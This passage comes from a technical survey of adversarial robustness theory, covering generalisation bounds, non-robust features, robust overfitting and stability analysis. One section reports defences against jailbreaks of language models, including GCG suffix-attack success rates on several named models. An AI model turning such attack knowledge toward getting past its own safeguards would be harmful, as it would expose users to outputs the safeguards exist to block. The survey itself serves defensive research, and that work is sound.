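With high probability, every model's robust loss on the population is at most its robust training loss plus twice this quantity and a term of order 1/√n.

Against a linear classifier, a maximum-norm attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. Because the subtraction is the same for all examples, its contribution to the Rademacher complexity is ε‖w‖₁ times the average of the random signs, and that average is of order 1/√n. If the class contains every w of Euclidean length at most 1, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d, and the attack adds up to about 0.4 · ε√d/√n. If the class instead limits ‖w‖₁ to 1, the added term has no factor of √d. Yin and colleagues proved that the adversarial bound does not depend on dimension under such ℓ1 limits.

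The clean complexity also contains the factor √d, so that factor alone does not explain the gap on images. For CIFAR-10 images of Euclidean length 28, the clean term can be as large as 28/√n. An attack at ε = 8/255 adds about 0.7/√n. For linear classifiers of bounded Euclidean length, the attack therefore accounts for very little of the bound on the generalisation gap.

For years, researchers could not extend this analysis to deep networks. The standard proofs treat a network one layer at a time and hold the inputs to each layer fixed. Under attack, the worst input depends on all the layers, so changing one layer changes the data that every other layer receives. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, solved the problem by comparing two networks at a single attacked input.

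Two networks with similar weights have similar losses at every allowed input, so their worst-case losses are similar too. Suppose one network has a worst-case loss of 0.9 on an example and another has 0.6. At the input where the first reaches 0.9, the second's loss is at most 0.6, so the two losses differ there by at least 0.3, the gap between their worst cases. A grid of weight settings that approximates every network's loss at all allowed inputs therefore also approximates every network's worst-case loss.

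For a network with l layers of width at most h, inputs of norm at most B, and weight matrices whose Frobenius norms (the square roots of their sums of squared entries) are at most M₁, …, M_l, the resulting bound is of order

(B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n

This form holds for ℓ2 attacks, and a maximum-norm attack adds a factor of √d. For some datasets and activations, Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form without the width and depth factors.

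They then trained 88 networks of the VGG family, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the gaps between test and training error were as follows.

| Training | Gap on clean images | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.45 points | not informative (100% error on both sets) |
| Adversarial | 26.34 points | 58.90 points |

The product of the weight norms, divided by the margin, was consistently larger in adversarially trained networks. Xiao and colleagues connect this to the increase in the clean gap from 10 to 26 points. The evidence is a correlation, since the bound is too large to be informative. The norm products for CIFAR-10 run from about 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶, and dividing by √50,000 reduces them only by a factor of about 220.

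Their explanation of the rise from 26 to 59 points is weaker. Both figures come from the same network, so the weights cannot explain the difference, and Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the larger constant in the adversarial bound. Most of that constant is the width factor h, which comes from the method of proof and does not appear in their lower bound. The radius ε affects the bound only through B + ε, and with pixel values between 0 and 1 it raises that sum by about 3%.

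### From smoothness to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust generalisation "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up in February for the squared loss. Let T be the clean training loss of a model with Lipschitz constant L. An attack changes each prediction by at most Lε, so the robust training loss is at most (√T + Lε)². No model's robust loss on the population can be below the noise level σ². Hence

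robust loss on the population − robust loss on the training set ≥ σ² − (√T + Lε)²

With σ² = 1, T = 0.25, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.51. At L = 5 the bound no longer guarantees a gap. A sufficiently smooth model that fits noise must therefore have a robust generalisation gap, because it keeps its memorised answers when the training points are attacked, but those answers do not help it predict new points.

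More and colleagues combined this inequality with Rademacher bounds for the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L. They found that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and Zhang had already proved a bound of that order for arbitrary bounded data, without an attacker, in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). When More and colleagues restricted the class to functions whose average squared robust loss is at most r, the lower bound on L depended on the attack radius and on √(r/n).

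Their formulas suggest that the change comes from keeping the term Lε in the calculation, although they attribute it to looking only at the functions that training might reach. The robust loss in their setting never exceeds 4, so r = 16 does not restrict the class, yet the bound still depends on the attack radius. When ε is fixed and n grows, the bound levels off at a constant proportional to 1/ε, so with plenty of data a model can fit noise only by varying sharply within the attack radius.

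The result does not yet connect network size to robust test error. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and More and colleagues note that it would do so only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The bound is also informative only when n^(−1/d) is small, and reaching 0.1 takes 10¹⁰ examples in ten dimensions and 10⁴⁰ in forty.

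## Deep-learning view: what adversarially trained networks learn

A network large enough to be robust can still learn a fragile rule, because many rules fit the same training images. Deep-learning theorists therefore study which input patterns, or features, a network learns to rely on and how adversarial training changes those features.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

Early explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as flukes of high-dimensional space or of a limited sample. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that ordinary networks are fragile because they use genuine regularities in the data that people cannot see. They defined a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the population. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is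 useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if

average of min { y·f(x′) : x′ in B(x) } > 0

A feature is non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful. An example is the weak feature in Balcan and colleagues' game, because the attacker could reverse its link with the label. Ordinary training can rely on such features because they reduce the error on clean inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues supported the claim with an experiment on relabelled images.

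1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule (the next class in the list).
3. Run PGD within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 until the network assigns the image to the target class.
4. Label the changed image with its target class.
5. Train a new network on the changed images and their new labels in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images with their true labels.

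To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a picture of a dog may carry the label "cat". Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The fixed-rule result is the stronger evidence despite its lower accuracy, because under that rule the visible content of every training image points to the wrong class. A network that relied on that content would misclassify nearly every test image, so the useful information must have come from the tiny perturbations.

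Two 2019 replies to Ilyas and colleagues limit their conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that with random targets the perturbations also leak a little robust information, which accounts for a small part of the 63.3% accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about real images. Non-robust features therefore explain only some adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

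They also ran the reverse experiment, changing the pixels of an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a given training image. The resulting images mostly contain features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on them gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at radius 0.25, compared with 4.5% robust accuracy for ordinary training on the original images. Adversarial training reached 82.5% robust accuracy at the same radius, so filtering the data recovers only part of the robustness.

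This account is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust training needs more data. If adversarial training discards fragile features, each image supplies less usable information, so the network needs more images. Ilyas and colleagues make this argument but do not calculate how many more it needs.

### Small dense components in the neurons

The relabelling experiment shows that networks use fragile features without explaining how gradient descent picks them up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, worked this out for a network with one hidden layer. Their inputs have the form

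x = Mz + noise

The features are the d perpendicular columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M. The hidden vector z is sparse, with about k non-zero entries, each between 1/√k and 1 in size. The label is the sign of w\*·z, where every entry of w\* is about 1 in size. Each hidden neuron responds only when its inner product with the input exceeds a threshold somewhat below 1/√k, which filters out most of the noise.

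At the random start, some neurons align slightly better with one feature than with the others, and ordinary training amplifies that lead. Such a neuron ends up, apart from its overall scale, with weights close to

M_j + (k/d) · (w\*₁M₁ + w\*₂M₂ + … + w\*_dM_d)

The first term is a clean feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second a dense mixture because it contains a little of every feature. The mixture appears because y(w\*·z) is never negative, so the direction Mw\* agrees with the label on every training input, and each gradient step adds a little of that direction to every neuron. This happens even when the noise is so strong that Mw\* would be useless as a classifier by itself.

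Suppose d is a million, k is 145 and every constant is 1. On a clean input, the mixtures contribute about 0.02 to an output whose typical size is 1. An attacker who moves the input a distance of 1/√k, about 0.083, against the mixture direction changes the response of each active neuron by 0.012. But about 145 neurons are active, and their changes all shift the output in the same direction. The total shift is about 1.7, which is enough to flip a typical label.

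Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training on such data produces a network with almost no standard error but a robust error close to 1. The proof holds with unlimited data and with a penalty on large weights, so a small sample cannot be the cause of the high robust error. The attack direction depends on the data, not on the random initialisation, which explains why an attack on one network also works on another.

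Allen-Zhu and Li then continued training on attacked inputs, at a radius slightly below 1/√k. An attacked input has an unusually large component along the mixture, so gradient steps now remove the mixture from the weights. The robust error falls almost to zero, while the weights change by only a small fraction of their size. They call this feature purification, because most of each feature was already correct and adversarial training corrects the rest. No linear classifier can match this robustness, because its weight vector must spread over all d features and an attack of length about 1/√d, here 0.001, defeats it. They also prove that low-degree polynomials and lazy-regime networks fail at radii that the trained network withstands.

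On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a ResNet-34 that started with over 80% clean accuracy and no robustness. Afterwards, it had over 42% robust accuracy and over 65% clean accuracy, and most neurons' weights were still strongly correlated with their values before adversarial training.

The theory leaves out some of what happens in practice. Its algorithm raises the neurons' thresholds on a fixed schedule instead of learning them, and it starts adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network. In the theory, training against a single-step attack is enough to make the network resist every attack of the same radius, but Mądry and colleagues found that real networks trained this way at large radii had no robustness to PGD.

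### From weak features to strong ones

Purification assumes that ordinary training has already found the right features. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed data on which ordinary training finds the wrong ones. Each input consists of many patches, like the small squares that a convolutional filter scans. A few patches contain a strong feature of the true class, with size α, like a cat's ears in a photograph. Many more contain a weak feature of much smaller size β, comparable to the length of the random noise in the patch, so a person would see only texture. All the features are perpendicular to one another.

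The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up their responses. Its activation is a smoothed ReLU, which grows like the cube of its input near zero and like a straight line further out. Let A be the size of a filter's weight on the strong feature and B the size of its weight on the weak one. Early in ordinary training,

A grows at a rate proportional to A² × (sum of α³ over the strong patches)

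B grows at a rate proportional to B² × (sum of β³ over the weak patches)

In Li and Li's simulation, each input had one strong patch with α = 2 and 15 weak patches with β = 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are 8 and 15, so the weak feature grows faster even though it is half as strong. Growth also accelerates with size, so a small lead widens quickly. If A (strong) and B (weak) start equal, A has only about doubled by the time B starts growing rapidly. The weak features then classify the training set, the gradient nearly vanishes, and A stops growing.

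An attacker with radius ε can reduce each feature by up to ε, which multiplies the strong feature's growth rate by (1 − ε/α)³. The simulation used ε = 1.2, so the sum for the strong feature drops from 8 to about 0.5. The attacker can erase the weak feature completely, which stops its growth. In the simulation, the network first learned the weak features, with perfect clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. After about 150 epochs, the weak features stalled and the strong ones became dominant. This switch takes time because Li and Li's attack is a single gradient step, which is small while the weights are small.

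For high-dimensional patches, the theorem shows that ordinary training produces a network with almost no standard error but a robust error close to 1, while adversarial training produces one with a robust error close to zero on new data. Both networks fit the clean training set equally well, so which one training reaches depends on gradient descent and the attack. The perturbation radius has to be comparable to β and far below α. By the growth formula, a much smaller radius would leave the weak features usable, and one above α would erase the strong features too.

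Li and Li found the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) by comparing accuracy on images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features with accuracy on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's features. This evidence is partly circular, because an ordinary network is likely to do well on images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features. The theorem also covers only single-step attacks and networks with one hidden layer.

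Adversarial training with a larger radius can remove more than the fragile features. In a simple model with features shared between classes, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proves that adversarial training gives the shared features no weight once the radius exceeds a threshold. The class-specific feature keeps a positive weight above and below the threshold.

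In both Li and Li's theorem and Allen-Zhu and Li's, robust error is close to zero on training and test inputs when there is enough data. Because neither theorem produces a robust generalisation gap, they explain the success of adversarial training better than its shortcomings. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), an earlier analysis of patch data, attributes the gap to networks memorising noise.

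### Why a robust teacher can produce a fragile student

The same kind of patch data can explain a failure of adversarial distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to match the output probabilities of a robust network (the teacher) on attacked images. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) attribute this to training images that the student cannot learn robustly.

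One study trained 60 models for each of four architectures, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and took each model at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 models misclassified the same 8,979 CIFAR-10 training images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10. Larger networks learn many of these images, so the images are not simply corrupt.

In Lee and Chung's model, each input has one signal patch and several noise patches. The signal is a feature u in most inputs and a feature v in a few. The student's weights must stay perpendicular to v, so it cannot respond to v. Both teachers recognise u. One also recognises v and gives confident labels on inputs containing it, while the other gives each label a probability of one half on those inputs.

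Let f be the student's score on an input that contains v and has the label +1, and let p be the probability that the student gives to that label. The confident teacher's target is 1, so the loss pushes f upwards with strength 1 − p, which is ½ when f = 0. The undecided teacher's target is ½, so the strength is ½ − p, which is zero when f = 0. The student cannot raise f through v, so under the confident teacher it fits the random noise in that input. An attacker can later exploit the weights that fit the noise.

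Lee and Chung proved that the student learns u under both teachers, but under the confident teacher its robust error on new inputs that contain u is close to one half or higher. Under the undecided teacher, the error approaches zero, at least for a training time longer than the confident teacher's student takes to fit the noise. A few inputs containing v, at most on the order of log d, are enough to cause the failure under the confident teacher. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way, because a hard label amounts to a fully confident teacher.

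They then compared two real teachers on CIFAR-10. Entropy measures a teacher's uncertainty, from 0 when it assigns all probability to one class to 2.30 when it assigns equal probability to all ten. The table averages results over five distillation methods.

| Teacher's entropy on the hard images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall from peak robust accuracy | Robust generalisation gap |
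|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.3% | 40.7% | 7.2 points | 53.2 points |
| 1.882 | 85.1% | 50.6% | 0.5 points | 28.1 points |

The choice of teacher changed the gap by 25 points, but the two teachers differ in more than entropy, so the table alone does not isolate entropy's effect. Lee and Chung also tested a larger collection of public robust models and found that a student's robustness correlated strongly with its teacher's entropy on the hard images, but negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy. The least realistic assumption is that the student cannot use v at all, since a real student presumably can represent difficult features, but poorly.

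### Learning a robust rule from the prompt

All of these analyses consider networks trained for one fixed task. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, which can learn a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, an ability known as in-context learning. A transformer's attention layers update each item in the sequence with a weighted sum of other items. The weights come from inner products between items, normally passed through softmax, a normalising function. Linear attention omits the softmax, which makes the mathematics tractable.

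Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved in October that such a model can reach the lowest possible robust error on tasks that it has never seen. Each task has two Gaussian classes with opposite means, and different tasks are random rotations of one another. The prompt contains N clean labelled examples and a query, which an attacker may move by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. Before rotation, the class means are μ and −μ, and both classes have covariance matrix Σ. The best robust classifier is then linear, with weights

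w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ ≥ 0 solves τ‖w‖ = ε

The attacker has the same effect as extra noise of variance τ in every direction, which matters most for features that vary little. Suppose two independent features have means of 2 and 0.3 and variances of 1 and 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are (2, 30), which give a standard error of 0.02% and a robust error of 71% at ε = 0.5. At that radius, τ is 0.26 and the best robust weights are (1.59, 1.13), which lower the robust error to 5.5% but raise the standard error to 1.4%. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues described a similar inflation of variances when they fitted Gaussian classes adversarially.

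The transformer can build these weights layer by layer. One layer can average the examples, each multiplied by its label, which estimates the rotated μ, as Schmidt and colleagues' simple learner does. Each further layer can multiply the result by the examples' covariance matrix, so L layers can form combinations of μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. Let r be the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the classes differ. The best robust weights are a combination of the first r of these vectors, so r layers are enough, and the two-feature example needs two layers.

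Kumano proved that if training finds the exact minimiser of the robust loss, adversarial training over T tasks brings the robust error within a constant times (1/√T + 1/N) of the minimum. Ordinary training leaves a fixed excess robust error whenever r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. If r is 1, the best ordinary and robust classifiers are the same, as in the ℓ2 example that Bhagoji and colleagues analysed. The larger sample requirement that Schmidt and colleagues found also appears inside the prompt, where ordinary prediction needs one example and robust prediction needs on the order of √d for the same excess error.

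In simulations with d = 100 and r = 10, a ten-layer adversarially trained model came very close to the minimum, and a two-layer model did nearly as well. So r layers are sufficient but not always necessary. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention to separate pairs of image classes, and tested them on classes absent from training. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

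The model in the proof is much simpler than a real transformer. It has no softmax and none of the fully connected layers that normally follow attention, and the attacker does not perturb the examples in the prompt. All tasks share the same μ and Σ apart from the rotation, so the model can learn the right τ during training and never has to infer it. Kumano's proof that gradient training reaches the best robust rule covers only two layers with a single trainable matrix.

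### Larger models and shifted tasks

In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, related robustness to the size of a transformer. Their attacker leaves the inputs alone and changes which tasks the model meets, and the model's training is ordinary. Each task is a linear regression with its own coefficient vector. The attacker may shift the distribution of these vectors by up to ρ in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For one layer of linear attention, they bound the risk by

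ordinary risk + C₁ρ√(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N) + a term of order 1/N

Here m is the length of the vectors that each attention unit compares, and C₁ does not depend on ρ, m or N. If the second term dominates the increase in risk, quadrupling m allows twice the shift for the same increase.

That growth cannot continue indefinitely under this bound, because the third term does not depend on m. With 100 examples and an allowed risk increase of 1, the third term alone limits ρ to about 4.5 for any m. Zhang and colleagues also show that the trained model performs ridge regression, with the same formula for every m. The factor √(d/m) comes from a separate bound on the model's sensitivity.

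On synthetic tasks with m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew as m^0.45, close to the predicted square root. Tests on 21 pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters gave only qualitative support, and models that could not learn from prompt examples showed no such benefit. A single linear layer that solves regression problems is much simpler than a language model. The result also concerns a different kind of robustness from what adversarial training provides.

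### Perturbing a language model's embeddings

Adversarial training of language models defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Searching for a worst-case prompt is slow because text consists of discrete units called tokens. Continuous adversarial training instead runs PGD on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. It is not obvious why this should protect against real text, since the perturbed vectors may not correspond to any prompt.

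Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered an explanation in April. Their model has one layer of linear attention and a trainable embedding matrix, and it solves linear regression from N prompt examples. During training, the attacker perturbs the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead perturbs the last M examples themselves by up to b, which stands in for a harmful suffix. Let s₁, …, s_d be the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and let s_min be the smallest. Up to constants, the robust risk is at most

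(1 + Mb²/N²) · (s₁⁴ + … + s_d⁴) / (s_min⁴ + ε⁴) + 1

For a fixed embedding matrix, the first term falls as the training radius grows, so perturbing embeddings lowers the bound for attacks on the inputs. However, under the formula, the trained model's prediction shrinks to zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero resists every attack but is useless, and the constant term in the bound covers errors of that size. The bound therefore does not distinguish robustness from shrinkage. Fu and Wang also derived the solution for an upper bound on the training loss, not for the loss itself.

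The bound suggests keeping the singular values neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. They tested the method on six language models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a harmful suffix, and how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers on ordinary tasks to those of a fixed reference model.

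| Model | GCG success: original | Continuous training | With penalty | Win rate: original | Continuous training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
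| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training made GCG less successful on all six models but lowered their quality on ordinary tasks. Adding the penalty restored much of the lost quality on Vicuna and some on Mistral, but Llama-3.1 lost another 16 points. When Fu and Wang added the penalty, they also lowered the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself preserve quality. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen2.5. The experiments support training on perturbed embeddings as a defence, but they are weak evidence for the theory's account of singular values.

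## Deep-learning view: why robust test error can rise during training

In the analyses of patch data, networks learn a feature first and fit noise later, so the length of training can matter as much as the data. On real images, robust test error often falls at first and then rises partway through training, even though the robust training loss keeps falling. Some theorists attribute this robust overfitting to the network memorising training images, and others to the sensitivity of training to single examples. Others have worked out when a network can fit its adversarially perturbed training set completely without robust overfitting.

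### How large the rise is

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust test error throughout training. They cut the learning rate after 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and again after 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, but rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Test error rarely rises like this in ordinary training of deep networks, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

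The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives their results for maximum-norm attacks, with the final error averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Radius (0–255 scale) | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
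| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

For ImageNet, training continued from a published robust model. Under ℓ2 attacks, the rise in robust test error ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet. Even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43.2% of the test images under attack, so robust overfitting accounts for only about eight points of the final 51.4% error.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the network saved at the epoch with the lowest error on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compared early stopping with other standard remedies, including cutout and mixup, on a ResNet-18. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on weighted averages of pairs of images.

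| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error of the final or selected network |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

No other remedy beat early stopping by itself, and only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better.

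Early stopping also explains why TRADES, a 2019 method, appeared much better than PGD training. TRADES adds to the loss on clean inputs a penalty on how much an attack changes the network's output. Its published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 came from an early checkpoint, and the error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let training run to the end. Early-stopped PGD training with the same architecture and test attack reached 42.3%.

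Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor wider networks prevented robust test error from rising during training. Smoother schedules gave smoother error curves, but these still turned upwards and their lowest errors were higher. Increasing the width kept lowering the best robust test error, but the error then rose substantially at every width.

Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, affects training with single-step attacks and is much more abrupt. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under PGD falls from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resists the single-step attack.

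In May 2026, Lee and Chung described robust overfitting as a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging (using the average of the weights from many training steps) only partly relieve. The amount of overfitting depends heavily on the training recipe, and in their distillation experiments it almost vanished when the teacher's predictions on the hard images were uncertain.

### Memorised regions around the training points

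A network can have low standard error, fit every attacked training image and still fail on attacked test images. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li build such a classifier directly. They start from a classifier f that labels clean inputs correctly but breaks under attack, and change its answers near the training points:

g(x) = yᵢ if x lies within ε of a training input xᵢ, and f(x) otherwise

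If the two classes are more than 2ε apart, any new input within ε of xᵢ has the label yᵢ, so the change does not increase the standard error. The robust training error is zero because g is correct throughout every training point's perturbation set. Most new inputs lie outside these sets, where g is as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as f.

A ReLU network can approximate g with about nd more parameters than it needs for f, up to logarithmic factors. Each training point takes about d weights to compute the distance from xᵢ and two neurons to approximate the switch at distance ε. A classifier that is robust on new data may need exponentially many parameters in the worst case. Li and Li suggest that this difference in size pushes adversarial training towards memorisation.

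To show that gradient descent can end up there, they analysed patch data. One patch of each input contains yαv, where v is a fixed unit vector and α is the signal strength. The other patches contain random noise perpendicular to v. The attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along v, with a radius just below α. At d = 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, the attacker removes 99% of the signal. The network has one hidden layer, and its activation raises positive inputs to a power such as 3. Training minimises a mixture of clean and attacked loss, in three phases.

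1. The filters align with v until the signal gives clean inputs the right label by a comfortable margin.
2. This alignment nearly stops. Clean inputs no longer produce much gradient, and attacked inputs retain too little signal to push the filters further towards v. With a cubic activation, a signal reduced to 1% of its size contributes only a millionth as much to the output.
3. The attacked training inputs still have a high loss, so the filters slowly align with the noise in each of them. This takes longer because each example supplies only 1/n of the average gradient. Eventually the network classifies every attacked training input correctly by its noise.

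The memorised patterns do not help on new inputs, which contain different noise. Li and Li proved that the final network has standard error and robust training error near zero, but robust test error of at least about one half. A robust classifier exists in this setting, because the sign of the remaining signal always gives the right label, but training does not find it.

The theorem describes the end of training and does not show that robust test error was lower earlier. It therefore explains the robust generalisation gap, which Li and Li also call robust overfitting, better than it explains the rise in robust test error. Their simulation, which reached 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust test accuracy, is even weaker evidence because it set ε equal to α. At that radius the attacker can erase the signal, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy on new inputs.

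### Training on random labels

In an earlier experiment, *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether real networks have the capacity for such memorisation. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which a network could fit only by memorising each image. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy, but PGD training did not converge with any architecture, optimiser, radius or number of attack steps they tried.

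Dong and colleagues attributed the difference between TRADES and PGD training on random labels to the order of learning. TRADES learned the clean images in its first 25 epochs, while robust accuracy stayed flat, and fitted the attacked versions later. PGD training uses attacked images from the start, and its gradients changed abruptly after small changes in the weights. To test this explanation, they started PGD training with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the attacked loss. PGD training then fitted the random labels too. Data augmentation, weight penalties and dropout (switching off random neurons during training) had little effect on memorisation.

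Networks can therefore memorise attacked images, but that does not prove that they do so when the labels are correct. Dong and colleagues argued that some correct labels act like noise, because training pushes the network towards full confidence in the given class even when an attacked image lies close to the boundary between two classes and such confidence is inappropriate. When they added a penalty on over-confident predictions, robust overfitting largely disappeared across several datasets, architectures and training methods. Lee and Chung's result is consistent with this, since their student learned from an uncertain teacher and so also avoided fitting confident labels on hard images.

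### Sensitivity to a single training example

Stability theory explains overfitting without referring to features or noise. A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's expected loss at every possible input by at most a small amount s. The expected gap between test loss and training loss is then at most s. This is because, if we replace a training example with a fresh one and retrain, the removed example is unseen by the new model, yet the expected loss on it has changed by at most s.

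Hardt, Recht and Singer used this idea in 2016 to bound the gap for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Suppose two runs start from the same weights, use the same learning rate r and draw examples in the same order, but one of the n training examples differs between them. Assume the loss is smooth and convex in the weights, and its gradient has norm at most L.

- At most steps, both runs draw the same example. A small enough step on a smooth convex loss does not move the two sets of weights further apart.
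- With probability 1/n, they draw the example that differs. This step can add up to 2rL to the distance between them.

After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2rLT/n. The losses differ by at most L times this distance, so the gap shrinks as the sample grows.

Adversarial training invalidates the claim about shared examples. Even when the two sets of weights almost coincide, the worst perturbation may lie on one side of the perturbation set for one run and on the other side for the other. These two inputs can be 2ε apart. If the weight gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance in the input, the two updates can differ by 2rKε, and this can happen at every step. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues therefore obtained the bound

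expected robust loss on the population − expected robust loss on the training set ≤ 2L(Kε + L/n) · rT

With L = K = 1, ε = 0.01 and n = 50,000 examples, Kε is 500 times as large as L/n. An earlier stability bound by Xing and colleagues did not depend on ε, so it did not approach the bound for ordinary training as ε went to zero.

The two runs are identical until they first draw the example that differs. With a fixed number of steps and a very large sample, they would probably never draw it, so the true gap would be close to zero even though the radius term does not shrink as n grows. The radius term can therefore matter only when training passes over the data repeatedly, as it does in practice.

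The bound also gives a reason to stop early, because the optimisation error falls roughly like 1/(rT) while the gap may grow with rT. The best number of steps is therefore proportional to 1/√(Kε + L/n), and quadrupling ε halves it when the radius term dominates. Averaging the weights over the run halves the bound on the gap without worsening the bound on the training error.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that, for some losses, the distance between the two runs grows at least in proportion to ε√T. They trained ResNet-18 networks at a constant learning rate, with maximum-norm radii from 2 to 10 on the 0–255 scale. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. The decline was close to linear in T at radius 2 and closer to √T at large radii, which lies between the two bounds. The shape of the curves supports the theory, but the theorem for a constant learning rate assumes a convex loss,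 and the constants L and K are unknown for real networks.

### Smoother networks, training methods and attacks

Neural networks do not have convex losses, but very wide ones can behave almost as if they did. Zhang, Wang and Arora, in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, proved in 2024 that for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, the distance between the two runs is at most of order

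r√T + rT/n + √(b·rT)

where b is the amount by which the attack's loss falls short of the worst case. A more accurate attack therefore gives a better guarantee. The result makes no assumption about the data distribution or the starting weights. It requires a width of at least order r²T², which is a limit on training time for a network of fixed width. Unlike the 2022 bound, it does not depend on the radius.

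Two other papers extend the stability analysis. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) makes the bound depend on the data distribution, which helps explain why some kinds of data poisoning reduce the generalisation gap. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) covers training across many cooperating machines, and its bound for convex losses again grows with the radius and the accumulated step sizes.

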